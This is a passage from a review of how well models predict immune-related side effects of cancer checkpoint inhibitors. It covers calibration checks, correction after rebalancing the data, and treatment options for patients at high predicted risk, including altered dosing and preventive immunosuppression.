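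**The curve** plots the predicted risk on the horizontal axis against the observed rate on the vertical axis. Where points fall below the diagonal, the predicted risks are too high. The curve can reveal errors that the intercept and slope miss, such as risks that are too high in the middle of the range and too low at both ends. But it needs more patients than the intercept or slope, and even a perfect curve only describes groups of people with the same predicted risk.

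**The Brier score** reflects both calibration and ranking, and depends on how common the event is. If 1.9% of patients have the event, a useless model that gives everyone a risk of 1.9% scores about 0.019, which looks excellent. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested a random forest that predicts low blood sugar in intensive care, where 1.85% of readings were low. The model's Brier score was 0.016, but its calibration slope was 0.11.

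Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve, but add that researchers still need to study how the event rate affects this number. If 5% of patients have the event, a study needs about 4,000 patients to reach 200 events. The external tests described in the previous section included only 20 cases for CIPHER and about 58 for the liver cancer model. With so few cases, a team can reasonably report only the calibration intercept and slope, with their uncertainty.

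### How irAE papers check calibration

Many papers don't check calibration, which is whether the predicted risks match how often the side effects occur. Only 20 of the 84 heart-toxicity models in the 2026 review had been checked for it. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, reports that machine-learning studies across medicine omit calibration more often than any other measure.

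Some papers present a measure of ranking as evidence of calibration. In *Development of a lung immune prognostic index-based nomogram model*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) predict irAEs in lung cancer patients who take sintilimab, a PD-1 drug. They report C-index values of 0.805, 0.825 and 0.775 in three groups of patients and describe these as "demonstrating good calibration". But the C-index, the equivalent of the AUC for data on when events happen, measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk.

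Xu and colleagues also drew calibration plots, which were close to the diagonal. However, each of the two validation groups had only 89 patients, so neither could contain 200 events. The team started with 391 patients from two outside hospitals and kept the 89 who best matched the training patients in age, sex, blood results and other characteristics. That matching removes many of the differences between hospitals that an external test is supposed to reveal. The plots also cover risk at two years, when few people were still under observation because half of the training patients had died by about ten months.

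**The Hosmer–Lemeshow test.** Pharmacists who built an irAE model on the records of 992 patients with various cancers relied on a Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which gave a p-value of 0.978 in 199 held-out patients. The test sorts patients into groups by predicted risk and compares the expected and observed numbers of events in each group. Its p-value is the chance of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if the model were perfectly calibrated. A high p-value means only that the test found no clear error, and the test often misses errors in small studies.

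Suppose a model predicts risks of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% for five groups of 40 patients. These risks imply that 60 patients will have severe side effects, but only 48 do (3, 6, 10, 13 and 16 in the five groups), so the predictions are a quarter too high overall. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test gives a p-value of 0.56, so it doesn't detect the error. With ten times as many patients and the same predicted and observed rates, the p-value is below one in a million. In a very large study, the test can also reject a model over an error too small to matter.

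A p-value of 0.978 is no better than one of 0.5, because a perfectly calibrated model is about equally likely to produce any value between 0 and 1. The p-value also doesn't show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low, or by how much. Van Calster and colleagues recommend against using the test.

In *Pre-treatment inflammatory markers can identify the risk of immune-related toxicity*, Zhang and Song (2026) describe a model that predicts irAEs of any grade from blood tests and clinical data. They built and tested it on the same 285 people with lung cancer, 91 of whom had an irAE. The Brier score was 0.118, against 0.217 for a model that gives everyone the average risk. The calibration slope was 0.987 and the intercept −0.012.

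These figures all come from resamples of the 285 patients used to build the model. The intercept is uninformative here because a regression model's average prediction matches the event rate in its own training data. The slope is probably too good, because the team chose eight inputs using all the patients and did not repeat the choice in each resample, so the test missed any overfitting from that step. Zhang and Song acknowledge this and call the model exploratory.

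### A heart model whose risks are at least twelve times too high

*Machine learning approaches to predict early cardiac immune-related adverse events* (Sayer, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had enough patients to check calibration properly. The study used records from 115 institutions to predict inflammation of the heart muscle or disease of the sac around it within 90 days of the first dose. An event counted only if the patient also had a hospital visit within a week of the diagnosis. Of 61,117 patients, 1,172 (1.9%) had an event.

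The team trained three models on 70% of the patients: an elastic net (a regression that shrinks weak effects), boosted trees and a random forest. It tested them on the other 18,335 patients, 364 of whom had events. The test AUCs were 0.717, 0.718 and 0.719. The forest's AUC on the training patients was 0.928, so it was badly overfitted.

The team excluded 34,748 patients who had no event and had spent less than 60 days on treatment, reasoning that they might not have been exposed or observed for long enough. But patients with an event stayed in however short their treatment was, and more than half of the events came within 30 days. The rule therefore inflates the risk in the same way as the follow-up rules in the section on defining the event. If the excluded patients had stayed in and truly had no events, the rate would have been 1.2% instead of 1.9%.

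The rule may also have distorted what the models learned. People who are very ill often stop treatment or die within two months. The rule removed such patients unless they had a heart event, so serious illness would look like a cause of heart inflammation. This may partly explain why metastatic cancer and weight loss were among the most important inputs in all three models. Sayer and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusion may have biased the selection of patients.

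The team tried eight ways of sampling the training patients and judged each by its G-mean, the square root of sensitivity × specificity. Down-sampling, which discards many of the event-free patients so that events make up a larger share of the data, was best for all three models. The team then sorted the test patients into tiers. Patients with a predicted risk below 0.5 were low risk. Of the rest, the top tenth were high risk and the others medium risk.

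| Tier | Elastic net | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 146 of 12,924 (1.1%) | 124 of 11,920 (1.0%) | 112 of 11,453 (1.0%) |
| Medium | 168 of 4,870 (3.4%) | 195 of 5,773 (3.4%) | 190 of 6,193 (3.1%) |
| High | 50 of 541 (9.2%) | 45 of 642 (7.0%) | 62 of 689 (9.0%) |

The tiers separate patients usefully, since the high tier had events at seven to nine times the rate of the low tier. But the low tier still contained 31% to 40% of all events. The predicted risks themselves are very inaccurate. The elastic net gave 5,411 test patients a risk above 50%, which implies at least 2,700 events, but only 218 occurred. These risks were therefore at least twelve times too high, and those from the other two models were at least thirteen times too high.

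Sayer and colleagues instead concluded from their calibration curves that the models underpredict risk. They divided the test patients into fifths by predicted risk and fitted a trend line through the five points. The top fifth had far more events than a straight line would suggest, which they probably took as underprediction. But a calibration curve has to be compared with the diagonal, where predicted and observed risk are equal, and a straight line through the points can lie far below it.

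### Undoing the rebalancing

Teams rebalance their data because accuracy is misleading when events are rare. Besides down-sampling (also called under-sampling), they use over-sampling, which duplicates patients with the event, and SMOTE, which creates artificial patients with the event by blending similar real ones. All three methods usually make the groups with and without the event equal in size, so a model trained on the rebalanced data predicts risks as if half of all patients had the event.

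The correction follows from counting. Take any group of similar patients and suppose the team keeps all those with the event but only a fraction k of those without it. The odds of the event in that group, meaning patients with it divided by patients without it, become 1 ÷ k times as large. The true odds are therefore:

true odds = k × predicted odds

If 1.9% of patients have the event, 19 in every 1,000 have it and 981 don't. To balance the two groups one to one, the team keeps 19 of the 981, so k, the fraction kept, is 0.0194. A predicted risk of 50% has odds of 1. Multiplying by k gives odds of 0.0194, or a risk of 1.9%. A predicted risk of 80% has odds of 4, which become 0.0775, or a risk of 7.2%.

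| Predicted risk after one-to-one rebalancing | True risk |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1.9% |
| 80% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 14.8% |

The true risk stays low over most of the scale and climbs steeply at the top, as Sayer and colleagues saw in their curves.

The main text of their article gives no down-sampling ratio, but the event rates in the tiers allow a rough estimate. With one event-free patient per event, a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to a true risk of 1.9%. This fits the observed rates, which were about 1% below the 50% line and 3% or more above it. With four event-free patients per event, the line would correspond to a true risk of 7.2%, and patients above it would have events at a higher rate than that. The observed rate above the line was 4.0% with the elastic net. The ratio was therefore probably one to one or close to it, although the tiers cannot prove this because the models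 may have other errors too.

The predicted risks must also be corrected for the 60-day rule. It kept about 63% of the event-free patients who would otherwise have qualified, so the odds must be multiplied by a further 0.63. A predicted 80% would then mean a risk of about 4.7% for someone starting treatment. This correction is approximate because the excluded patients were probably sicker than the rest.

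We can check the formula against real data from Andersen and colleagues, who trained models for ten medical prediction tasks, covering 605,842 patients, with and without one-to-one rebalancing. They report each model's calibration intercept. For the rebalanced models, the formula predicts that the intercept equals the log odds of the event rate. The table compares the reported and predicted intercepts for four of the tasks.

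| Task | Event rate | Intercept from the formula | Measured, over-sampling | Measured, under-sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed heart arteries | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.08 | −2.12 |
| Self-reported diabetes | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.71 | −1.83 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.27 | −3.42 |
| Survival after sepsis | 92.6% | +2.53 | +2.53 | +2.54 |

The agreement is close. The sign is positive for sepsis because the predicted event was survival and most patients survived, so rebalancing made the predicted chance of survival too low. The AUC changed by at most 0.01 in all four cases.

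Rebalancing did not generally improve ranking across the tasks. The typical change in AUC was between −0.002 and −0.01, and the Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080. The one clear exception was low blood sugar in intensive care, where under-sampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but also raised the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

Whether the correction is enough depends on what else went wrong. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) simulated regression models with event rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. After rebalancing, the typical calibration intercept at a 1% rate was −4.5 or lower. Re-estimating the model's intercept on the original, unbalanced training data brought the calibration intercept back almost to 0. This required no new patients, so Sayer and colleagues could do the same with their own data. For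 the overfitted random forest, they would have to use predictions for patients who were left out of the fitting.

More flexible models are harder to recalibrate. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) tested six kinds of model, including random forests and XGBoost, in 18 simulated settings. Models trained on the original data were always calibrated as well as or better than models trained on rebalanced data, and recalibration could not always fix the rebalanced ones. A likely reason is that rebalancing can also distort the calibration slope. Under-sampling leaves fewer patients to train on, which increases overfitting, and SMOTE can create artificial patients with impossible combinations of results. In one of the diabetes tasks in *Tipping the Balance*, SMOTE lowered a model's AUC from 0.84 to 0.73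 and its slope from 0.98 to 0.17.

*Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* proposes a correction for models trained on artificially balanced data. In its simulations and in data from a stroke trial, the uncorrected models were very poorly calibrated, and the corrected ones were generally better. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) finds that calibration worsens steadily as the amount of over-sampling increases.

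The simplest solution is to leave the data as they are and lower the cut-off to catch more events. In a study of ovarian tumours by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, 20% of the tumours were malignant. A regression model trained on the original data found only 31% of the cancers at a cut-off of 50%, with a specificity of 96%. Lowering the cut-off to 19% gave about the same sensitivity and specificity as rebalancing, roughly 70% to 75% for each, and kept the predicted risks correct.

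This advice has been slow to reach the researchers who design rebalancing methods. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviewed 71 empirical studies of SMOTE and its variants, and none of the studies reported a calibration measure.

### Correcting a model for a new hospital

A model can be well calibrated where researchers built it and wrong elsewhere, because the event is more common in one place than in the other. Suppose a team built a model at a hospital where 15% of patients had a severe irAE, and a clinic wants to use it where 5% do. The clinic can shift every patient's log odds by the same amount:

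1. The log odds of 15% are −1.73 and the log odds of 5% are −2.94, so the shift is −1.21.
2. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% has log odds of −0.85.
3. Adding the shift gives −2.06.
4. Log odds of −2.06 correspond to a risk of about 11%.

This is the rebalancing correction in another form. It assumes that patients with the event look the same in both places, as do patients without it, and that only the proportions differ. The assumption fails if the model's inputs already explain the difference in event rates. In the previous section's example, the model's predictions were still correct at a hospital that gives everyone one drug, although the event rate there was 15% instead of 23%. Shifting the predictions based on the two rates would wrongly lower everyone's predicted risk from 15% to about 9%.

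The shortcut can even shift the risks in the wrong direction. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting narrowed heart arteries, built on 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the condition. Another team tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, Austria, where 44% had it. Based on the two rates, the risks should go up, with an intercept shift of +0.56. But the measured intercept was −1.04, because the model's risks for the Innsbruck patients were already far too high.

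A clinic should therefore estimate the shift by running the model on its own past patients and calculating the intercept. This takes fewer patients than a calibration curve, but the estimate can still be imprecise. With 1,000 local patients and 50 events, the corrected risk of 11% in the example could be between about 9% and 15%. With 200 patients and 10 events, it could be between 6% and 19%.

The local results also show how much of the model needs correcting:

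- **Shift only.** This is enough if the slope is close to 1 and the curve has the right shape but lies too high or too low.
- **Shift and slope.** If the slope is clearly different from 1, the clinic can replace each patient's log odds with a′ + b × log odds(p), using the values measured locally. This suits a model that was overfitted but uses sensible inputs.
- **Refit the model.** If the curve still bends away from the diagonal, or some inputs have a different meaning locally, the clinic has to estimate the effect of each input again. In the three-hospital pneumonitis study, for example, a missing PD-L1 result seemed to carry different information at each hospital. In Innsbruck, where the slope was 0.63, refitting improved the calibration.

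Refitting a model needs about as many patients as building a new one, so most hospitals could not do it for a rare irAE. Correcting the shift and slope needs far fewer, but as long as the slope is positive, the order of the patients stays the same, so these corrections cannot fix a model that ranks patients badly.

Whichever correction a clinic chooses, it should check the result on patients whose data were not used to calculate it, both overall and in important subgroups. If the predicted risks are too high for patients on one drug and too low for patients on two, a single shift can correct the average while the predictions for both groups remain wrong. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* describes how a team at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York examined calibration in different groups of patients after the model had gone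 into use, then tested a recalibrated version.

### Why two good models can disagree about one patient

Two models with the same AUC can give a patient very different risks, sometimes because of poor calibration. Andersen and colleagues trained the same kind of model for undiagnosed diabetes on the original data and on under-sampled data, and the AUC was 0.84 both times. Judging by the intercepts, a person with a true risk of 4% would get a predicted risk of about 3% from the first model and about 58% from the second. Correcting the intercept would remove nearly all of this difference.

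Two models can also predict different risks for the same patient even when both are well calibrated. Suppose 1,000 patients are split into four groups of 250 by whether they take two drugs and whether they have a raised blood marker.

| Group | Patients | Events | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 250 | 5 | 2% |
| Two drugs only | 250 | 25 | 10% |
| Raised marker only | 250 | 25 | 10% |
| Both | 250 | 45 | 18% |

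Two perfectly calibrated models can predict different risks for the same patient. One model uses only the number of drugs. It predicts a 14% risk for patients on two drugs and 6% for everyone else, and it is perfectly calibrated because 70 of the 500 patients on two drugs had a severe side effect, as did 30 of the other 500. A second model uses only a blood marker and predicts 14% for patients with a raised marker and 6% for the rest. It is also perfectly calibrated, and both models have an AUC of 0.61. But a patient who takes two drugs and has a normal marker gets 14% from the first model and 6% from the second. The models give different risks for half of all the patients, and recalibration can't resolve this because neither model has a calibration error to correct.

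Real models differ in the same way. The three heart models had practically the same AUC, but only four inputs were among the 20 most important in all three: metastatic cancer, weight loss, lung cancer and disease of the lung's blood vessels. The boosted trees and the random forest shared seven more, while the elastic net shared only one more with the trees and two more with the forest.

Chance adds to the disagreement, because a model fitted to a different sample of patients would give somewhat different risks. The differences are larger when there are fewer events and when the team tries more inputs. Down-sampling increases them further. If Sayer and colleagues used a one-to-one ratio, they randomly left out about 98% of the event-free training patients, and another random draw would have produced a different model. In simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, the calibration slope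 of models built after down-sampling varied widely between runs.

A team can measure this instability by refitting its model on a few hundred random resamples of the training patients, repeating every model-building step each time, and recording the range of each patient's predicted risks. If a patient's risk ranges from 5% to 25% across the refitted models, the doctor should be told that range as well as the single figure of 14%. Adding a strong input that the model lacks reduces the disagreement between models, and adding patients reduces the part due to chance. In the example, a model that used both the drugs and the marker would give the patient on two drugs with a normal marker the correct risk of 10%.

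## What can be done for a patient at high predicted risk

An accurate risk prediction helps a patient only if doctors can act on it usefully. They can watch the patient more closely, order extra tests, involve a specialist early, choose a gentler regimen, give a drug to prevent inflammation, or withhold the checkpoint inhibitor. The first three put little burden on the patient, but almost no trial evidence supports them. Gentler regimens have reduced severe side effects in randomised trials, though some may shorten survival. No preventive drug has yet been shown to work.

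### Monitoring, extra tests and early referral

A nurse can phone a patient every week to find inflammation at grade 1 or 2, when prompt treatment may avoid a hospital stay. The calls cannot stop inflammation from starting. Avoiding a hospital stay this way is plausible for colitis or hepatitis, which often worsen over days or weeks. It is less plausible for irAEs that destroy hormone-producing cells. *Antitumor immunity and immune-related toxicity during immune checkpoint inhibition* (Shi, Li and Yan, 2026) notes that diabetes caused by these drugs generally results from permanent loss of the cells that make insulin. Early detection can prevent a dangerous crisis, but the patient will still need insulin.

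No published trial appears to have tested whether extra monitoring of flagged patients prevents severe irAEs. The argument for it is that it is inexpensive and does not interfere with the cancer treatment. The main burden is staff time. In the earlier example, CIPHER, the CT model for pneumonitis, flagged 198 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those developed the condition. Calling each flagged patient for ten minutes a week for 12 weeks would take about 400 hours, or ten hours for each patient who develops pneumonitis. Patients also face worry and extra scans for coughs that turn out to be colds.

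Extra baseline tests matter most when an existing illness could affect later results. Heart disease can raise troponin, so a doctor who sees a high value in week six needs to know whether it was already high before treatment. Without that baseline, the doctor might unnecessarily stop an effective cancer drug. Chest CT and breathing tests provide a similar baseline for people with existing lung disease.

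Repeating a test during treatment makes more sense for high-risk patients, because a smaller share of the alarms is false. Suppose a troponin test detects 90% of myocarditis cases and gives a false alarm in 5% of other patients. About 15% of the alarms are real if 1% of patients develop myocarditis, and about half are real if 5% do.

With early referral, a heart, lung, bowel or joint specialist sees the patient before any side effects appear, or at least agrees a plan with the cancer team. The nearest evidence comes from people who already had myocarditis. Shi and colleagues describe 40 such patients. Muscle and heart damage killed 6 of the first 10. The hospital then introduced systematic checks of the breathing muscles, earlier ventilation and stronger immune suppression, and 1 of the next 30 died. The team changed several things at once, so the effect of early recognition alone is unknown.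 Referral can harm a patient if it delays the first infusion.

### What guidelines say about risk before treatment

Guidelines support these mild measures but go little further. Four of the main ones come from ASCO, the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO), the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN, an alliance of US cancer centres) and the Society for Immunotherapy of Cancer (SITC). All four deal mainly with irAEs that have already appeared. Before treatment, they recommend taking a history that covers autoimmune disease and ordering baseline tests, with extra heart or lung tests for some patients.

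None of the four appears to recommend a prediction model or to set a predicted risk at which care should change. Doctors therefore judge risk from a few factors, such as an autoimmune disease, a transplanted organ, damaged lungs, or a plan to use two drugs. This caution is reasonable because doctors still lack a validated risk factor for individual patients.

### Less ipilimumab, or none

Most of the evidence on gentler regimens comes from melanoma, where the usual combination is nivolumab with ipilimumab. The standard schedule is four doses of 1 mg nivolumab and 3 mg ipilimumab per kilogram of body weight, followed by nivolumab alone. In the CheckMate 511 trial, researchers randomly assigned 360 patients to this schedule or to a "flipped" one, with 3 mg nivolumab and 1 mg ipilimumab.

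In the review *Nivolumab plus ipilimumab in metastatic melanoma*, severe events that doctors attributed to treatment (grades 3 to 5) occurred in 33.9% of patients on the flipped dose and 48.3% on the standard dose. Giving about seven patients the flipped dose instead of the standard one would spare one of them a severe event. The biggest difference was in the liver, where 7.2% had a grade 3 or 4 event on the flipped dose, compared with 16.3% on the standard one. In the bowel the figures were 6.1% and 10.7%, and in the hormone glands 2.8% and 7.3%.

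After three years, 59% of patients on the flipped dose were alive, compared with 61% on the standard dose, according to *Melanoma Management*. The cancer had not progressed in 38% of patients on the flipped dose and 43% on the standard dose. These differences are small, but the trial was designed to compare side effects, and with 180 patients in each group it was too small to compare survival precisely. The true survival rate with the flipped dose could be anywhere from about 12 points lower to 8 points higher than with the standard dose. *Melanoma Management* describes the flipped dose as the preferred option, which is defensible, but the trial doesn't prove that it is as effective as the standard dose.

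The flipped dose looks even better in a later comparison from ordinary practice, *Evaluation of the flipped dose NIVO3+IPI1 in patients with advanced unresectable melanoma*. Severe irAEs occurred in 30.6% of 209 patients on the flipped dose and 51.1% of 190 on the standard dose. Tumours shrank substantially in 48.8% of patients on the flipped dose and 36.9% on the standard dose. After adjustment for other differences between the groups, the death rate at any given time was 41% lower on the flipped dose (hazard ratio 0.59).

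Doctors chose the dose in the later study, so the survival gain probably reflects differences between the patients that the adjustment missed. The researchers suggest that patients who tolerate treatment better receive more doses. But in CheckMate 511, a randomised trial, patients on the flipped dose did not live longer, even though more of them went on to maintenance treatment (57% against 42%). The drop in side effects is more believable because it agrees with that trial. Regulators have not approved the flipped dose for melanoma, which may limit its use in some countries.

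Dropping ipilimumab reduces side effects further. In the CheckMate 067 trial, researchers randomly assigned 945 people with advanced melanoma to nivolumab plus ipilimumab, nivolumab alone or ipilimumab alone. Wolchok, Chiarion-Sileni and colleagues published the ten-year results in *Final, 10-Year Outcomes with Nivolumab plus Ipilimumab in Advanced Melanoma*. The survival figures in the table come from MedPath's *CheckMate 067*, and the side-effect figures come from *Outcome and treatment-related adverse events of combined immune checkpoint inhibition*.

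| Trial | Regimen | Severe treatment-related events | Alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckMate 067 | Nivolumab alone | 21% | 37% at ten years |
| CheckMate 067 | Ipilimumab alone | 28% | 19% at ten years |
| CheckMate 067 | Both, standard dose | 59% | 43% at ten years |
| CheckMate 511 | Both, standard dose | 48% | 61% at three years |
| CheckMate 511 | Both, flipped dose | 34% | 59% at three years |

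If 100 patients took nivolumab alone instead of both drugs, about 38 fewer would have a severe event and about six fewer would be alive after ten years. With 315 patients in each group, the survival difference is uncertain and could be anywhere from 14 fewer patients alive to two more.

Median survival can exaggerate the benefit of adding a second drug. It was 71.9 months with both drugs and 36.9 months with nivolumab alone, according to Dixon (2024) in *Advanced Melanoma*, but this doesn't mean the second drug doubles how long a patient will live. The median is the time by which half the patients have died, so when survival curves flatten out near 50%, as they do in melanoma, a gap of a few percentage points can move it by years. Ten-year survival is more useful to a patient choosing between one drug and two.

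A middle option is to combine nivolumab with relatlimab, which blocks another checkpoint, LAG-3, instead of with ipilimumab. *Overall survival and response with nivolumab and relatlimab in advanced melanoma* reports that the pair held the cancer back for a median of 10.2 months, against 4.6 months with nivolumab alone. The hazard ratio for death was 0.80, with a confidence interval of 0.64 to 1.01, so a survival benefit is likely but not established. The trial compared the pair only with nivolumab, so it can't show whether patients who take relatlimab in place of ipilimumab live as long.

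Whether a gentler regimen is less effective depends on the disease. After surgery for melanoma, the gentler drug worked better. *New paradigm for stage III melanoma* describes a trial that randomly assigned 906 patients to a year of nivolumab or high-dose ipilimumab. After 12 months, 70.5% of those on nivolumab were free of recurrence, compared with 60.8% on ipilimumab, and 14.4% had a severe side effect, compared with 45.9%. Choosing between these two drugs doesn't require a model, because nivolumab is better for patients whether their risk of side effects is high or low.

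Dropping ipilimumab can reduce severe side effects much less in lung cancer than in melanoma. *Nivolumab Plus Ipilimumab vs Nivolumab for Previously Treated Patients* reports a randomised trial in squamous lung cancer, a common type often caused by smoking. Severe treatment-related events occurred in 39.5% of patients on both drugs and 33.3% of those on nivolumab alone. The difference was about six percentage points, compared with 38 in melanoma. Doctors generally use less ipilimumab in lung cancer, which probably explains much of why the gap is smaller. A clinic considering a gentler regimen needs figures for the patient's own cancer and dose.

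### Preventive immune suppression

Another approach is to keep the stronger cancer treatment and add a drug that dampens inflammation. Several teams have tried this, mostly in people with melanoma who took ipilimumab and nivolumab.

| Preventive drug | What it does | Patients and design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budesonide | Steroid that acts mainly in the bowel | 115, randomised against placebo | Diarrhoea of grade 2 or worse in 32.7%, against 35.0% on placebo |
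| Tocilizumab, with flipped-dose ipilimumab | Blocks the receptor for interleukin-6 (IL-6), a protein that drives inflammation | 71, no comparison group | Severe irAEs in 22% |
| Tocilizumab, with standard-dose ipilimumab | As above | 35, no comparison group | Severe irAEs in 40–44% by week 12 |
| Sarilumab, with ipilimumab, nivolumab and relatlimab | Blocks the IL-6 receptor | 33, no comparison group | Severe irAEs in 12% by week 24 |
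| Infliximab or certolizumab | Block TNF, another inflammatory protein | 32 treated, no group without a TNF blocker | Severe drug-related events in 4 of 12 and 13 of 20 |
| Vedolizumab | Keeps immune cells out of the bowel wall | 12, no comparison group | Grade 3 diarrhoea or colitis in 2; stopped early |

**Budesonide** was tested in the only completed randomised trial in the table and made no detectable difference to the rate of diarrhoea. Patients took ipilimumab alone, at 10 mg per kilogram, more than three times the dose now standard in melanoma. With roughly 57 people in each group, the trial could not rule out a useful effect. Budesonide might have lowered the true rate by as much as 20 percentage points or raised it by as much as 15. The researchers nonetheless advised against using it for prevention, which is still sensible.

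Researchers compared the 22% rate of severe side effects in the first tocilizumab trial with the 34% rate for the same immunotherapy doses in CheckMate 511, but the two trials counted different events. CheckMate 511 counted every severe event that doctors attributed to treatment. The tocilizumab trial's registry entry, Syfrah's *NCT03999749* (2019), limits the count to listed immune-related problems for which the patient received immune-suppressing medicine, plus hormone disorders. This narrower definition would give a lower rate even if tocilizumab had no effect.

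Rates also vary between trials of identical treatment. The standard combination caused severe events in 59% of patients in CheckMate 067 and 48% in CheckMate 511, a gap about as large as the supposed benefit of tocilizumab. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell a drug effect from this variation.

By contrast, severe irAEs in the second tocilizumab trial were about as common as with the standard combination without tocilizumab. *Tocilizumab Combined With Nivolumab and Ipilimumab in Advanced Melanoma* (Carter, 2024) reports them in 44% of the 25 patients who took tocilizumab every two weeks. The team suspected that the dose was too low and gave the next 10 patients weekly injections for the first six weeks. Four of them (40%) had a severe irAE, and three were hospitalized. Both rates cover only 12 weeks. The groups are too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but the results give little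 reason to expect a large one at the standard ipilimumab dose.

The low rate of severe irAEs with sarilumab may also be due to the ipilimumab schedule. According to Veeva's *Interleukin 6 receptor inhibitor sarilumab in combination with ipilimumab nivolumab and relatlimab*, patients in this trial receive ipilimumab every eight weeks instead of every three, which would probably reduce severe irAEs even without sarilumab. The researchers also looked for blood proteins that could predict a severe irAE before treatment and found none, but with about four severe cases among 33 patients, they had almost no chance of finding one.

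The next stage of this trial randomly assigns 72 patients to the three cancer drugs with or without sarilumab. It is the most informative prevention study under way, but it is small. If sarilumab cut the rate of severe irAEs from 30% to 12%, a comparison of two groups of 36 would reach statistical significance only about half the time. OncLive's *Dr Mehnert on Next Steps for the Evaluation of Quadruplet Therapy* gave June 2026 as the expected date for results, but none appear to have been published.

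Researchers tested adding the TNF blockers infliximab or certolizumab to immunotherapy in 32 patients and concluded that it was safe. However, 17 of the patients had a severe drug-related event, about as many as one would expect without a preventive drug.

In *Phase 1b Study of Tovorafenib, Plozalizumab or Vedolizumab*, Sullivan, Tsai and colleagues (2025) decided in advance not to expand the vedolizumab group if two or more patients developed grade 3 diarrhoea or colitis. Two did, and they read this as a sign of limited effect. However, the rule was strict for such a small group. If vedolizumab did nothing and severe bowel events occurred at the 10.7% rate seen in CheckMate 511, a group of 12 would still have two or more cases over a third of the time. The trial therefore provides little evidence either way about whether vedolizumab works.

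**Effects on cancer control.** A drug that calms the immune system might also weaken its attack on the tumour. The trials so far show no obvious loss. In the budesonide trial, tumours shrank in 12.1% of patients on budesonide and 15.8% on placebo, and median survival was 17.7 months on budesonide and 19.3 months on placebo. In the first tocilizumab trial, 57% of patients responded, compared with an expected 47%. But the budesonide comparison is small and the tocilizumab trial had no control group, so neither could reveal a moderate loss of benefit.

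Doctors accept this uncertainty when they treat a severe irAE, because the patient is already in danger. Shi and colleagues argue that prevention needs stronger proof of safety, because some of the people who take the drug would never have had a severe irAE. If a model flags 100 patients and 20 of them go on to have the event, the other 80 take the preventive drug without needing it. Blocking IL-6 or TNF also raises the risk of serious infection, and IL-6 blockers can hide an infection by keeping C-reactive protein low.

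Yuan and colleagues, whose pneumonitis model used tissue slides, suggest giving IL-6 blockers early to patients the model flags, but they did not test this. Their patients had lung cancer and took PD-1 or PD-L1 drugs, while the prevention trials above enrolled people with melanoma on ipilimumab. The suggestion also conflicts with current guidelines, which recommend IL-6 blockers only for irAEs that steroids have failed to control, according to *Case Series*, a 2026 report on bile duct inflammation.

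Preventive treatment is better supported in people who have already had an irAE and want to restart immunotherapy. According to the review *The clinical characteristics, mechanism and management of immune checkpoint inhibitor-related arthritis*, tocilizumab prevented joint symptoms from returning and allowed patients to stay on the cancer drug for longer. A general risk model adds less for these patients because the doctor already knows which organ is at risk and has seen how the patient reacts.

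### Withholding the drug

Withholding the checkpoint inhibitor prevents every irAE, but the patient gives up any chance of benefit. In advanced melanoma that is a large loss. Ten-year survival in CheckMate 067 was 37% with nivolumab and 19% with ipilimumab, and it would probably have been lower with neither drug. Side effects kill roughly 0.3–1.3% of patients on these drugs. Even a patient with a 13% risk of fatal side effects, ten times the upper figure, might do better with nivolumab than without it.

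The alternative treatment may also have severe side effects. Patients whose melanoma has a mutation in the BRAF gene can take a pair of targeted drugs instead. Sullivan and colleagues note that these drugs shrink the tumour in about 60–70% of patients, but more than half have a severe adverse event and the response is often short-lived.

The balance is different after surgery, which may already have cured the patient. A cured patient gains nothing from a checkpoint inhibitor but can still develop diabetes or lasting joint pain from it, and chronic irAEs are common among patients treated after surgery. A high predicted risk, especially of a permanent irAE, could reasonably shift the decision towards close follow-up without the drug.

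Among patients with advanced cancer, the case for caution is clearest in those with a transplanted organ, because immunotherapy can cause the immune system to reject the organ. Shi and colleagues describe a kidney recipient with melanoma who developed both rejection and colitis on a PD-1 drug. Doctors controlled both by adding sirolimus, an anti-rejection drug, and the cancer treatment kept working. One case is not enough to estimate how often this approach would fail.

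### Patients who already have an autoimmune disease

Doctors have long known, without any model, that people with autoimmune disease are at higher risk. The treatment of these patients shows what can happen when doctors act on a prediction before they have good evidence on how to respond.

The trials that led to immunotherapy's approval in melanoma excluded people with autoimmune disease, according to *Immunotherapy for Melanoma in Patients with Altered Immune Systems*. The review also cites a national study in which 55% of patients with metastatic melanoma would have failed those trials' entry criteria, for this or other reasons. The first trial of tocilizumab for prevention also excluded people with active autoimmune disease, apart from type 1 diabetes, some thyroid disease and mild skin disorders, so it could not show whether the drug helps the people who might need it most.

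Doctors often advised patients with an autoimmune disease against checkpoint inhibitors, but many received them anyway. *Immune checkpoint inhibitors in cancer patients with autoimmune disease* (Le, Sun and colleagues, 2025) pooled 52 studies, most of them case series or studies of past medical records. Some also included patients without an autoimmune disease, which allowed a comparison.

| Outcome in patients with autoimmune disease | Rate | Ratio to patients without it (95% interval) |
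|---|---|---|
| Any irAE | 61.0% | 1.23 (1.12–1.35) |
| Flare of the existing disease | 29.5% | |
| New irAE | 32.5% | |
| irAE of grade 3 or worse | 23.8% | 1.08 (0.95–1.23) |
| Stopped treatment because of side effects | 14.3% | 1.40 (1.11–1.78) |
| Tumour shrank substantially | 33.3% | 0.94 (0.83–1.07) |

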